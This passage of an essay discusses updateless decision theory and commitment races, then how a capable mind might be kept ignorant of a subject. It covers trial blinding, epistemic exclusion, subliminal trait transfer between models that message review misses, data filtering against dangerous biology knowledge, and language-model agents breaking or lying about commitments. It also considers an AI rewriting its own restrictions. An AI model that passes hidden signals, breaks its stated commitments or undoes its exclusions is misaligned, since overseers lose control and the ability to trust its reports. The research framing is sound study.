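The devices in the previous section hold an agent to its plan from outside. An agent that kept to its plans without help could learn anything, because new information would change its actions only in ways the plan allowed for. In theory, updateless agents work this way. Despite the name, they learn as much as other agents do, but they keep to the policy that is best according to their prior.

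### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed the standard example in a short 2009 post, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest and very accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000 ($10,000 in Nesov's version), but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent first hears of the game when Omega announces that the coin has landed heads and asks for the money.

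Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that updates has learned that the coin landed heads, so it gives tails a probability of zero. Paying would now cost it $100 and gain it nothing, so it refuses. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry, points out that causal and evidential decision theory both refuse here, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked before the toss.

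For an agent that updates, seeing the result of the toss is therefore harmful, even if it is free. Suppose Omega let the agent put its answer in a sealed letter. If the agent had not yet seen the coin, it would write that it pays after heads. It should pay up to $450 to avoid seeing the coin before it writes.

Good's theorem does not cover this case, because what the agent gets after tails depends on what it would do after heads. Let f be a policy and f(e) the act it prescribes after evidence e. If the payoff after each result depends only on the act taken after that result, then

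max_f Σₑ P(e) EU(f(e) | e) = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e)

The left side is the value of the best policy under the prior, and the right side is the value of looking and then choosing, as in Good's proof. When the two sides are equal, updating and updateless agents do equally well. In Nesov's problem, the agent cannot choose the best act for each result separately, so the two sides are not equal.

Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Let Δ be how much being a payer raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. A policy of paying costs $50 on average and brings in $500 × Δ, so it is better if Δ is above 0.1. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives a similar condition for Newcomb's problem. An agent whose theory implies taking one box does better if its theory affects the prediction by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large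 one, which is 1 in 1,000 with the usual sums. If its theory has no effect on the prediction, taking both boxes is better.

Many people still find it absurd to pay for a prize they already know they won't get. One reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. A man is out when the sellers call, so his neighbour buys him a ticket, and it loses. Two other readers agreed that he owes the neighbour $100. But he also has a friendship to protect, and nobody said that the neighbour would have kept the winnings if the man had been unwilling to pay for a losing ticket.

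A symmetrical version of the problem gives a better argument. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $1,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays is certain to end up $900 richer, while one that never pays gets nothing. So caring about the result that didn't happen can leave an agent richer whichever way the coin lands, although in Nesov's original an agent that pays after seeing heads is $100 poorer.

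The best policy also depends on who else may be making predictions. Another reader imagined No-mega, which rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose its reward is also $1,000, and the agent meets No-mega instead of Omega with probability p. Paying is worth $450 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $1,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.31.

### Wei Dai's theory

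Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai published a theory that recommends paying, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a program whose input is everything it remembers and perceives, and whose output is its act. The program works out what would follow if it gave a certain output for its present input. One consequence is that any other program that runs it, or runs something logically equivalent, would get the same output. So if Omega predicts the agent's act by running a copy of the agent, the agent's choice to pay also determines the prediction.

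Dai's agent keeps its original weights on possible worlds instead of setting some to zero and rescaling the rest. It can still leave out any world that its present output does not affect. In ordinary problems this gives the same result as updating. For example, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and the agent must state the probability that the next ball drawn will be red. It scores best on average if it always gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. This is 1/2 for the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball has been removed, the same probabilities a Bayesian would give.

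A later version chooses the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

Here E is one way events could unfold, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows policy f. Before taking in any input, the agent computes the expected utility of every policy and picks the policy with the highest. From then on it only has to look up which act that policy prescribes.

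Nobody has a full account of how to compute M. It requires probabilities for what other programs would do if this program gave a certain output, but that output is a mathematical fact the agent has not yet worked out. Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". Meulemans and colleagues claim to capture part of the idea with ordinary Bayesian inference, since their embedded agents act as if their choices decide which universe they live in and which policy they are running. But these agents still condition on what they have observed, so the approach alone gives them no reason to pay Omega after heads.

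### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers had studied similar problems before Nesov and Dai, under the name "dynamic choice". A naive chooser makes the plan that looks best and abandons it when another act looks better. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will later do and picks the best plan she will actually carry out. A resolute chooser, whom Edward McClennen defended in 1990, adopts the best plan and sticks to it because it was her plan.

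Suppose each of them hears about Omega's game before the toss. The sophisticated chooser may be able to sign a contract, as Nesov suggests, that requires her to pay a third party $1,000 if she refuses Omega. Let c be the cost of drawing up the contract.

| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Act after heads | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated, without a contract | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |
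| Sophisticated, with a contract | Sign and pay | Pays | $450 − c |
| Resolute | Pay | Pays | $450 |

The sophisticated chooser is consistent because she never makes a plan that she later breaks. But if, before the toss, she could change how she chooses, she would make herself resolute.

Resolute choice also helps with temptation. If the man with the cheese dish were resolute, he could learn his exact risk and eat the dish only if the risk was 0.1, without a doctor or a restaurant to hold him to it. Whether people can do this by deciding to is a question for psychology.

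Updateless choice goes further than resolute choice, at least if resolution means keeping to a plan one has made. In Nesov's problem, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it has no plan to keep. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the plan it would have made.

### Which information may change the act?

Yudkowsky objected to Martín Soto's 2024 essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that "you should never need to remain ignorant of anything". For an updateless agent, he argues, learning just means responding to news as its past self would have wanted. The agent can watch the coin, because seeing heads will not stop it from paying. Yudkowsky thinks information can harm other agents precisely because they are not updateless.

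Soto replied that the agent must still decide beforehand which facts may change its actions, and its prior can get this wrong. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π and asks for $100 if the digit is even. An agent that doesn't yet know the digit has the same reason as before to become one that pays. The digit may also be useful to it elsewhere. If the agent foresees that a quiz host will ask for the digit, it can plan to use it in the quiz and ignore it when dealing with Omega. But it cannot foresee every situation in which the digit might matter.

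If an agent learns everything first and then decides which facts to use, that decision can depend on any of them. An agent that learned that the digit was even, and then considered whether to let this affect its dealings with Omega, would see that doing so could save it $100. If the agent rules out reconsidering in this way, it is again relying on its prior.

Yudkowsky and Soto agree that an updateless agent can safely know things, but they disagree about how much this achieves. Yudkowsky's claim is true if policies are judged by the prior, because an updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected value under that prior. Soto asks how well such policies would turn out in a world that the prior describes badly, and the definition of an updateless agent does not settle this.

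### Commitment races

Soto's main worry is about agents that deal with one another. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Suppose each driver loses 10 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other loses nothing. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other can only swerve or crash, so he swerves. Each driver therefore wants to be the first to throw out the wheel.

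Suppose each driver thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other has already thrown out his steering wheel. The expected loss from throwing out his own is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If he waits to find out, he expects the other to throw his out first, and so expects to lose 1. Both drivers therefore throw out their wheels and lose 10 each.

Kokotajlo points out that "first" here depends on how much an agent has learned about the other when it commits itself, not on clock time. An agent that works out by reasoning that the other will go straight is in the same position as one that sees the wheel fly out of the window. An agent therefore has a reason to commit itself before thinking about the other at all. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, so an agent that becomes updateless early makes them all when it knows least.

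In another of his examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different formulas for a fair bargain. One might think an even split of some resource is fair, while the other thinks it should get 60 per cent. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not see this coming, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they are wise enough, although he is not certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that an agent gains no power over others by committing itself without thinking. Either the agent is as stupid as a rock, or something more intelligent made it that way and others will bargain with its maker instead. The essay also notes that real bargainers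 have more options than going straight or swerving.

Yudkowsky, too, expects very intelligent agents to find ways to coordinate. Soto doubts that intelligence is enough, because coordination gets harder as agents get smarter. A program that keeps getting better at Go will eventually beat every human, but it will never beat a copy of itself more easily. In the same way, smarter bargainers can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to cheat. It isn't clear which ability would grow faster.

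A reader of Soto's essay suggested going straight just often enough that bullies regret their commitment. If the two drivers agreed to toss a coin for who swerves, each would expect to lose 0.5. A driver who has thrown out her wheel loses 10 in a crash, so she would have done better to accept the coin toss if the other driver goes straight slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. Against someone already committed, the other driver accepts an expected loss of about 1.45 instead of 1 to discourage others from committing. This policy works only if bullies foresee it and both sides accept the coin toss as fair. If they disagree about fairness, as the two AIs do, each may end up punishing the other.

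Agents can also make their commitments conditional on each other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided commitment leads the players to cooperate, but cooperation becomes stable if each commits to cooperate on condition that the other does. However, the players may have to show each other their strategies or source code, which is often impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early schemes of this kind required the two programs' code to match exactly, so a harmless difference could prevent cooperation. Programs that simulate each other are more flexible, but simulation can also make new threats possible.

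Human owners may make a race to commit worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that some commitments by AI agents are credible only if people cannot cancel them. A company or government that wants its threats believed therefore has a reason to hand over control to its agents. The report also argues that the ability to commit generally strengthens an agent that uses it carefully, which makes the race tempting.

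### Partial updatelessness

An agent can use some of what it learns and ignore the rest. Soto says that an agent updates on a fact if it would have acted differently had the fact been different. Suppose a driver in a game of Chicken may learn whether the other driver's steering wheel is gone, whether the road is icy, and whether there is a child in the other car. He can commit to ignoring any, all or none of these three facts, which gives eight possible commitments.

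Soto arranges these in a lattice, a diagram that links each combination to the larger ones that contain it. At one end the driver ignores nothing, and at the other he ignores all three facts and always does the same thing. Ignoring the wheel and the ice is more updateless than ignoring the wheel alone. But ignoring only the wheel and ignoring only the ice can't be ranked against each other, because each lets the driver use a fact that the other ignores.

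The driver would like to ignore whether his opponent has thrown out the steering wheel, so that nobody gains by doing it, and still slow down for ice. He is less sure whether to ignore the child in the other car. To decide, he has to consider how people drive with children on board. If he concludes that the other driver would never swerve, he has learned what he wanted to keep out of his decision.

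Real agents face the same problem on a larger scale, because they could learn endlessly many facts, most of which they haven't thought of yet. They cannot list what to ignore, so they need a rule that sorts facts as they arrive. A simple rule, such as ignoring any message that contains the word "straight", is predictable but crude. A more sophisticated rule would have a copy of the agent examine each fact and pass on only those that are safe to use. But then the agent cannot easily predict what the rule will do, and the copy's decisions may depend on the facts it was supposed to filter out. The agent also learns by working out the consequences of either rule, so in practice it has to stop thinking at some point and accept a rule it only partly understands.

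One reader proposed that an agent should update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin toss, but would use any mathematical fact it worked out. It would have no reason to avoid clear thinking or to rush into commitments for fear of what it might work out. It would lose money when Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, but the reader doubted that such cases are common.

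Soto objected that philosophers have long doubted that there is a sharp line between logical and empirical truths, and that other agents may not respect the line even if it exists. The reader thought that an agent could draw the line for itself by separating what it observes from what it calculates. This seems workable for many purposes, but it doesn't protect the agent in Chicken. If the other driver is a program whose code the agent can read, the agent can calculate that the program will go straight, and will then swerve. The proposal therefore lets a simpler, more stubborn opponent bully the agent, but it lowers the risk of a crash. That tradeoff may be sensible when the agent loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing.

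### Ideas missing from the prior

An updateless agent relies on its prior permanently, and some priors can never be corrected. A prior may also omit a possibility. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* illustrates this with a driver, Alice, who plays Chicken, with the same payoffs as above, against a predictor. The predictor foresees her whole policy and responds in its own interest. If her policy is always to go straight, it will swerve, and she loses nothing. If her policy is to swerve when she sees it go straight, it will go straight, and she loses 1.

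Suppose the predictor might be crazy and go straight whatever Alice's policy is. If this has probability c, she loses 10c on average by always going straight and 1 by being ready to swerve. She should be ready to swerve if c is above 1/10. But if it has never occurred to her that a predictor could be crazy, she will settle on always going straight.

She then sees the predictor go straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that it might be crazy. A closed-minded agent would keep its old policy, while an open-minded one asks what prior it should have had from the start, given the ideas it has now, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior. If Alice decides that c should have been 0.2, her old policy loses 2 in expectation and swerving loses 1, so she swerves. She is still updateless in that she does not treat the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy. If she had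 settled on 0.05, she would have driven on.

A sane predictor can exploit this by going straight on purpose, which makes Alice think of a crazy predictor and swerve. She loses 1, while a closed-minded driver would have lost nothing because the sane predictor would have swerved. Center on Long-Term Risk considers a second version, in which Alice returns to her old policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit her this way. But then she can no longer swerve for a crazy predictor either. Having both protections in every case is impossible, and Center on Long-Term Risk prefers the version that is best according to the improved prior.

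Alice could have reserved some probability for "something I haven't thought of". A reply in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* accepts that this might reduce the risk of bad commitments, but says she must still decide what to do when the specific idea arrives. If she then set the new probability by giving every new idea the same weight as the old one, c would be 0.5, and anyone who could make her imagine a new kind of madman could make her swerve. An estimate based on how often such drivers occur would be harder to exploit.

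### Updatelessness on hostile hardware

Updatelessness protects an agent from misusing true information. This protection depends on the agent computing its policy correctly, recognising its situation, and then following the policy. A hostile part of the agent could interfere with any of these steps.

McAllister's procedure has the safest timing, because the agent computes the policy before any input arrives. But with only ten yes-or-no observations there are 1,024 possible inputs, and with two acts there are 2^1,024 policies, far more than any computer could check one by one. A real agent will leave much of the work until a situation arises and then ask what it would have planned. By then, a biased part of the agent has a stake in the answer. The official whose brother-in-law bids for road contracts may ask himself which criteria he would have fixed in advance, and sincerely conclude that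 he would have given great weight to local experience, which his brother-in-law has. Open-mindedness gives the bias another way to influence him, because he can always discover a consideration that his earlier self should have thought of. Writing down the weights before the bids come in is cruder, but it leaves him much less to reinterpret.

The agent may also be wrong about its situation, so a policy of paying Omega becomes a policy of paying anyone who seems to be Omega. For each genuine request for $100, there is on average one other game in which the coin lands tails and the agent receives $1,000, a net gain of $900. Each impostor takes $100, so the policy breaks even at nine impostors per genuine request. If fewer than one request in ten is genuine, the agent should refuse them all.

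In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, readers raised the stakes until Omega was asking people to murder 15 others. One commenter gave the argument for ethical injunctions, that someone who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to be really facing it. Another replied that the same applies to anyone who seems to meet Omega at all. That is true, but being wrong does far less harm when the stake is $100 than when it is murder.

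An updateless agent can allow for this in its prior. It can choose beforehand the best response to use whenever it *seems* to face such a request, taking into account the cases in which its own mind has failed. If most apparent reasons for murder come from malfunctions, the best policy is never to act on them. Yudkowsky's injunctions can therefore be part of an updateless policy, as long as a sound part of the agent chooses the policy.

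The same point weakens a well-known objection to acting on the prior. In one forum writer's variant of an example by the philosopher William MacAskill, an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover the room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, which the agent can see. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in that box only if she expected the agent to take the other one. Judged beforehand, a policy of taking the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb avoids the cleanup at almost no risk, so an updateless agent takes that box and burns to death.

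However, no physical agent could be that sure of its information about the predictor. Suppose cleaning takes 3 hours and the agent has 400,000 hours left to live. If the chance that somebody put a bomb there regardless of any prediction is above about 1 in 130,000, taking the right box is the best policy by the prior's standards too. Actual agents would therefore rarely have to burn, though this doesn't answer the objection for an agent that has the certainty described in the example.

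Finally, a part might fail to carry out the policy. Neth's Ann, who may commit the gambler's fallacy after watching a coin toss, could adopt the policy of taking the safe bet whatever she sees. If she always follows it, she can watch without loss. But if, with probability η, her impulse overrides the policy and she takes one of the other bets, watching costs her η/2 dollars on average, so she should look away, as she should without the policy.

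An agent's announced intentions are weak evidence that it will act on them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often language-model agents broke their commitments in repeated games against copies of the same model. Llama agents broke about 10 per cent of their commitments in a game about sharing a common resource, but almost 99 per cent in a game about whether to go to a bar that might be crowded. GPT agents broke 97 per cent in the first round of a game about contributing to a public good and 5 per cent in the tenth. Some of these agents may have been lying, in which case they followed their real policy and only the announcement was false. Either way, an observer could not learn η for such an agent from its promises or from its record in a different game.

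In the free-test example, a hostile part that does the opposite of what the policy prescribes does as much harm as a part that reads the test backwards equally often, so the agent should again refuse the test once η exceeds 1/6. Being updateless does not help if the part that acts is faulty.

A part that faithfully carries out a policy can also be dangerous if the policy is bad. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless, and he later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself. Because he couldn't reliably control his future actions, he escaped a commitment he had made before he understood the problem.

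## Whether a capable mind can be kept ignorant of one subject

An agent that cannot rely on one of its parts to follow a policy may still be able to keep that part ignorant. A lecturer who covers the names on her students' essays can expect this to work, because the prose seldom reveals who wrote it. Keeping a fact from a part is harder when that part can work it out from other things it knows, and harder still when the agent has to hide the fact from itself.

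### When someone else holds the key

Medical trials provide good evidence of how useful this kind of ignorance is. Researchers give a new treatment to one group of patients and not to another, and an assessor judges how each patient has done. An assessor who knows which patients had the new treatment may see the improvement she hopes for, so in a blinded trial someone else keeps the list and the assessor doesn't see it.

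*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The odds of failure in a group are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. The odds ratio divides the treated group's odds by the other group's, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', which means they judged the treatment more favourably.

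A few changed judgements can produce a gap of this size. Suppose each group has 100 patients, and blinded assessors count 40 failures among the treated patients and 50 among the others. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50) = 0.67. If an unblinded assessor judges ten more of the treated patients to be successes, the ratio falls to (30/70) / (50/50) = 0.43, which is 0.64 times as large. In the typical real trial, reclassifying 3 per cent of the patients would have closed the gap. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78 per cent of patients in the median trial, so an unblinded assessor could check her work against a blinded colleague's, find that they mostly agreed, and still be badly biased.

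Unblinded assessors were more generous than blinded ones to both groups, recording 18 per cent fewer failures among untreated patients and 35 per cent fewer among treated ones. Equal generosity to both groups would have distorted the comparison much less. Blinding therefore only has to stop assessors from treating the two groups differently, even if their assessments remain inaccurate.

Hróbjartsson's group later made the same comparison for outcomes scored on a scale, in a review of 24 trials, and for the time until an event. Medical Xpress reported the 24-trial review in *Clinical trials with nonblinded outcome assessors have high observer bias* (2013). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* presents these results alongside studies that compared trials with blinded assessors to separate trials without them. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related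 harms* also compared separate trials, but looked at harm from medicines.

| What the researchers compared | Outcome | Unblinded result relative to blinded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assessments in the same trial | Success or failure | Odds ratio 0.64 times as large | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Two assessments in the same trial | Score on a scale | 0.23 standard deviations more favourable | 0.06 to 0.40 |
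| Two assessments in the same trial | Time until an event | Hazard ratio 0.73 times as large | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| Different trials | Objective and subjective together | Odds ratio 1.01 times as large | 0.90 to 1.13 |
| Different trials | Harm from medicines | Odds ratio 1.00 times as large | 0.94 to 1.07 |

The comparisons within a trial deserve more weight because both assessors judged the same patients, whereas two trials can differ in many other ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also rates the evidence from within trials as more certain. But these trials mostly measured outcomes that required personal judgement, so they provide little evidence about outcomes such as death.

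Physicists have a similar problem with their data. A team that gets a surprising result looks for mistakes, while a team that gets the expected one is tempted to stop looking, so mistakes that bring a result closer to the expected value are more likely to go unnoticed. In a blind analysis, the team hides the result from itself until it has settled its method. One way is to add a secret number, called an offset, to the result.

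1. Someone outside the team has a computer draw a random number between −10 and 10, say 3.2, and keeps it secret.
2. The analysis software adds this number to every lifetime that it reports. The data imply a lifetime of 99.1, but the team sees 102.3.
3. The team decides which measurements to discard and how to correct for flaws in the detector. If discarding some noisy measurements changes the reported lifetime to 102.8, the team learns that this decision matters by 0.5. It can't tell whether the result has moved towards 100 or away from it.
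4. The team writes down its method and agrees to publish whatever result it gives.
5. The outsider reveals the offset. The team subtracts 3.2 and publishes a lifetime of 99.6.

The offset hides how the result compares with earlier ones, but it cancels out when the team compares two versions of its own analysis, so the team keeps most of the information it needs. The range of possible offsets has to be wide, because an offset between −0.1 and 0.1 would hide almost nothing. The procedure also combines deliberate ignorance with precommitment. Without the agreement in step 4, a team that disliked 99.6 could change its method.

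Both arrangements depend on the hidden fact staying with the person who holds it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which the assessors had found out who got which treatment, for example because X-rays showed a ceramic material used in the new treatment. A physicist with access to the raw data could also learn the lifetime by calculating it with a different program.

### Hiding a subject from oneself

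*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examines whether language models can ignore what they know. The models were asked to forecast events whose outcomes they had already learned in training, and were told to disregard those outcomes. A model can avoid any mention of the outcome in its reasoning while its forecast still benefits from knowing it. Because this makes the reasoning a poor test of ignorance, the researchers judged the models by the accuracy of their forecasts.

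*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) studies models that play a character and reveal facts the character cannot know. In one experiment, models first listed what the character could perceive, then answered from that list. This reduced the use of hidden facts by 65 per cent on average, but some models included hidden facts in their lists. One did so in 91 per cent of its lists about speech that the character could not understand.

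In another experiment, an outside system prepared the character's view of the scene, replacing each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." The average use of hidden facts fell from about 61 percentage points to zero, and the models still used the facts the character was allowed to know. Like the sealed list in a medical trial, the outside system worked because it withheld the hidden facts from the model.

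*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) considers a much more ambitious kind of ignorance, in which an AI would not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or would model it only in a restricted way that made its predictions less accurate than they could be. For the exclusion to last, the AI would also have to not want to model that subject, or it might remove the restriction when it rewrote its own program. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build such an AI.

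He mentions two subjects that designers might want to exclude. One is human minds. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person who could suffer, a danger Yudkowsky calls mindcrime, and an AI that could predict its programmers well could manipulate them. The other is distant alien civilisations and superintelligences. An AI that worked out what such a mind would demand of it might start to comply, even though no signal had passed between them. An AI that never thinks about distant minds might be safe from their threats, just as the father at sea without a radio was safe from kidnappers because no threat could reach him.

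Preventing mindcrime and preventing manipulation require different degrees of ignorance. To avoid mindcrime, the AI must not perform a certain kind of detailed calculation, but it can safely learn from statistics that most people sleep at night. To prevent manipulation, designers might have to exclude even rough knowledge of people, because a person can flatter a friend without a detailed model of the friend's brain.

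Yudkowsky's clearest example of the difficulty is a mathematician who is very good at everything else but must never know whether 333 is prime. It isn't, since 333 = 3 × 3 × 37, and ordinary arithmetic reveals this in many ways:

- A number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its digits is, and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.
- Anyone who multiplies 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) gets 333.
- Anyone who factors 666 soon reaches 2 × 333 and has to decide whether to go on. Stopping there treats 333 as prime, and going on shows that it isn't.
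- There are 66 primes below 330 and 68 below 340. Someone who knows these totals, and knows that 331 and 337 are prime, can conclude that 333 is not.

Yudkowsky mentions the digits and the multiplication, but the factoring and the counting reveal the answer just as surely. A designer could remove all of these methods, but that would make the mind poor at mathematics. The designer could instead block them only when they were about to answer the question about 333. Some part of the mind would then have to recognise every calculation that led to the answer, and that part would hold much of the knowledge the designer wanted to exclude.

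### How the knowledge gets back in

A mind can recover an excluded fact by inferring it from related facts, by drawing conclusions from the gap in its knowledge, or by receiving messages from a part of itself that knows the fact.

The most obvious problem is that a capable mind can infer facts about the excluded subject from related facts. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except what is in one person's basement. The AI could better predict that person's electricity bill if it had a variable that rises when a freezer is running downstairs. He suspects that many simple designs would lead the AI to build something that was technically not a model of the basement but did the same job.

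*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that language models can make this kind of inference unprompted. The researchers trained a model on text that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Three such distances are usually enough to locate a point on a map. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any intermediate reasoning. Removing every document that states a fact is therefore not enough to keep a model ignorant of it if other documents together imply it.

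A gap can also be informative. A mathematician who could settle every number below 1,000 except 333 would soon notice the exception, but could do so without knowing the missing answer. The doctor who planned to tell a man only bad news about his tolerance for cheese would have revealed good news by staying silent, because whether she spoke depended on the result. If designers exclude the question about 333 whatever the answer is, a mind that notices the gap learns only that they wanted to hide the answer, but if they exclude only dangerous answers, it can infer that this one is dangerous.

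Messages from an informed part are the hardest channel to police, because a message can carry information that doesn't appear in its content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, have it generate sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. They then train a "student" model on the numbers. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard experiment as starting with two copies of the same model and adding the trait only to the teacher. When asked for its favourite animal after training, the student sometimes says that it loves cats.

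Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is real but fragile. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers about animals before training, and in 98 per cent after training on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured wolves. This increase required the same opening line, which told the model that it was ChatGPT, before both the training examples and the test questions. Without that line in the test, the figure was 13 per cent. The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. When Nief and colleagues retrained the whole model, the effect disappeared.

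Other results from 2026 make the channel look less predictable, though not necessarily stronger. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) followed students throughout training and saw traits appear suddenly, reverse or fail to transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's favourite could also make a student more likely to name similar colours, so a test for only the original trait can miss part of what transferred. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), where each student taught the next, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly along the chain. That paper also describes work in which ordinary prose carried a trait between models with different architectures, which number sequences had mostly failed to do.

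So far these experiments have mainly transferred simple preferences, such as a fondness for wolves, which amount to much less than knowledge of a subject. But they show that someone can read every message between two parts and still miss what one is passing to the other. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing prevention methods require the designer to know which trait to look for. Yanagisawa and colleagues reduced the transfer by penalising changes in the student's predictions. This worked best early in training, but a stronger penalty also made the student learn less of its intended task.

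### Models that never read about a subject

Developers can keep a language model ignorant of a subject without its cooperation by removing that subject from the text it learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biological knowledge related to weapons. They made a list of suspicious terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training text. In a milder version, for the last stage of training, a second program checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

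When the models had to answer questions without a list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the forbidden material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it.

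O'Brien and colleagues found that a model whose training text had been filtered to remove a subject could still reason well about it when given a passage containing the answer. A further method, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, prevented this. No defence they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model on the subject and supplied the passage. They also added false documents about the subject to the training text, which often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents still taught them to recognise plausible answers.

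Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. A model trained on unfiltered text would have needed only a seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about a thirtieth. Performance on biology fell slightly, as one would expect if the two subjects share many facts.

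Filtering depends on the quality of the program that labels the text. Rathi and Radford's best labeller disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can make up for a poor labeller, but it also removes more harmless text.

Rathi and Radford also found that a simple classifier could tell medical tokens from others almost as well using a filtered model's internal states as using an unfiltered model's. But with the filtered model's states, it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. They suggest that the models had learned to separate the kinds of text they had trained on from the kinds they hadn't. This was useful because they could teach a filtered model to decline medical questions more easily than an unfiltered one. It also means that a mind can recognize an excluded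 subject without knowing much about it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether developers could do better than filtering a subject out of the training data by also suppressing it during training. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after a standard method of making a trained model forget, and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression.

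Suppression made the attack require 20 times as much training, and the advantage of suppression grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of the text the model originally trained on. The measure also makes relearning look easier than the tests in *Deep Ignorance* do, perhaps because a model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, without learning much medicine. After a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical exam questions than the merely filtered one.

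*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers replace the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the training text. The models cannot attach facts to names they have never seen. A separate program acts as the outside keeper, replacing the names in each question and restoring them in the answer. This works for names because they are easy to find and replace. It would be much harder for a subject such as virology, whose facts are spread across ordinary words.

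### A mind that notices the gap

The models in these experiments did not try to find out what they were missing. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a more capable mind would. The essay imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people but built for a single task, such as producing two strawberries that match cell for cell. Its makers have given it an exclusion so that it won't think about distant superintelligences. The argument then runs as follows:

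1. The AI becomes somewhat more intelligent than its makers. It cares about them, so it needs to know that the people giving it instructions really are its makers.
2. While thinking about this, it finds that its thoughts stop whenever they turn to distant superintelligences.
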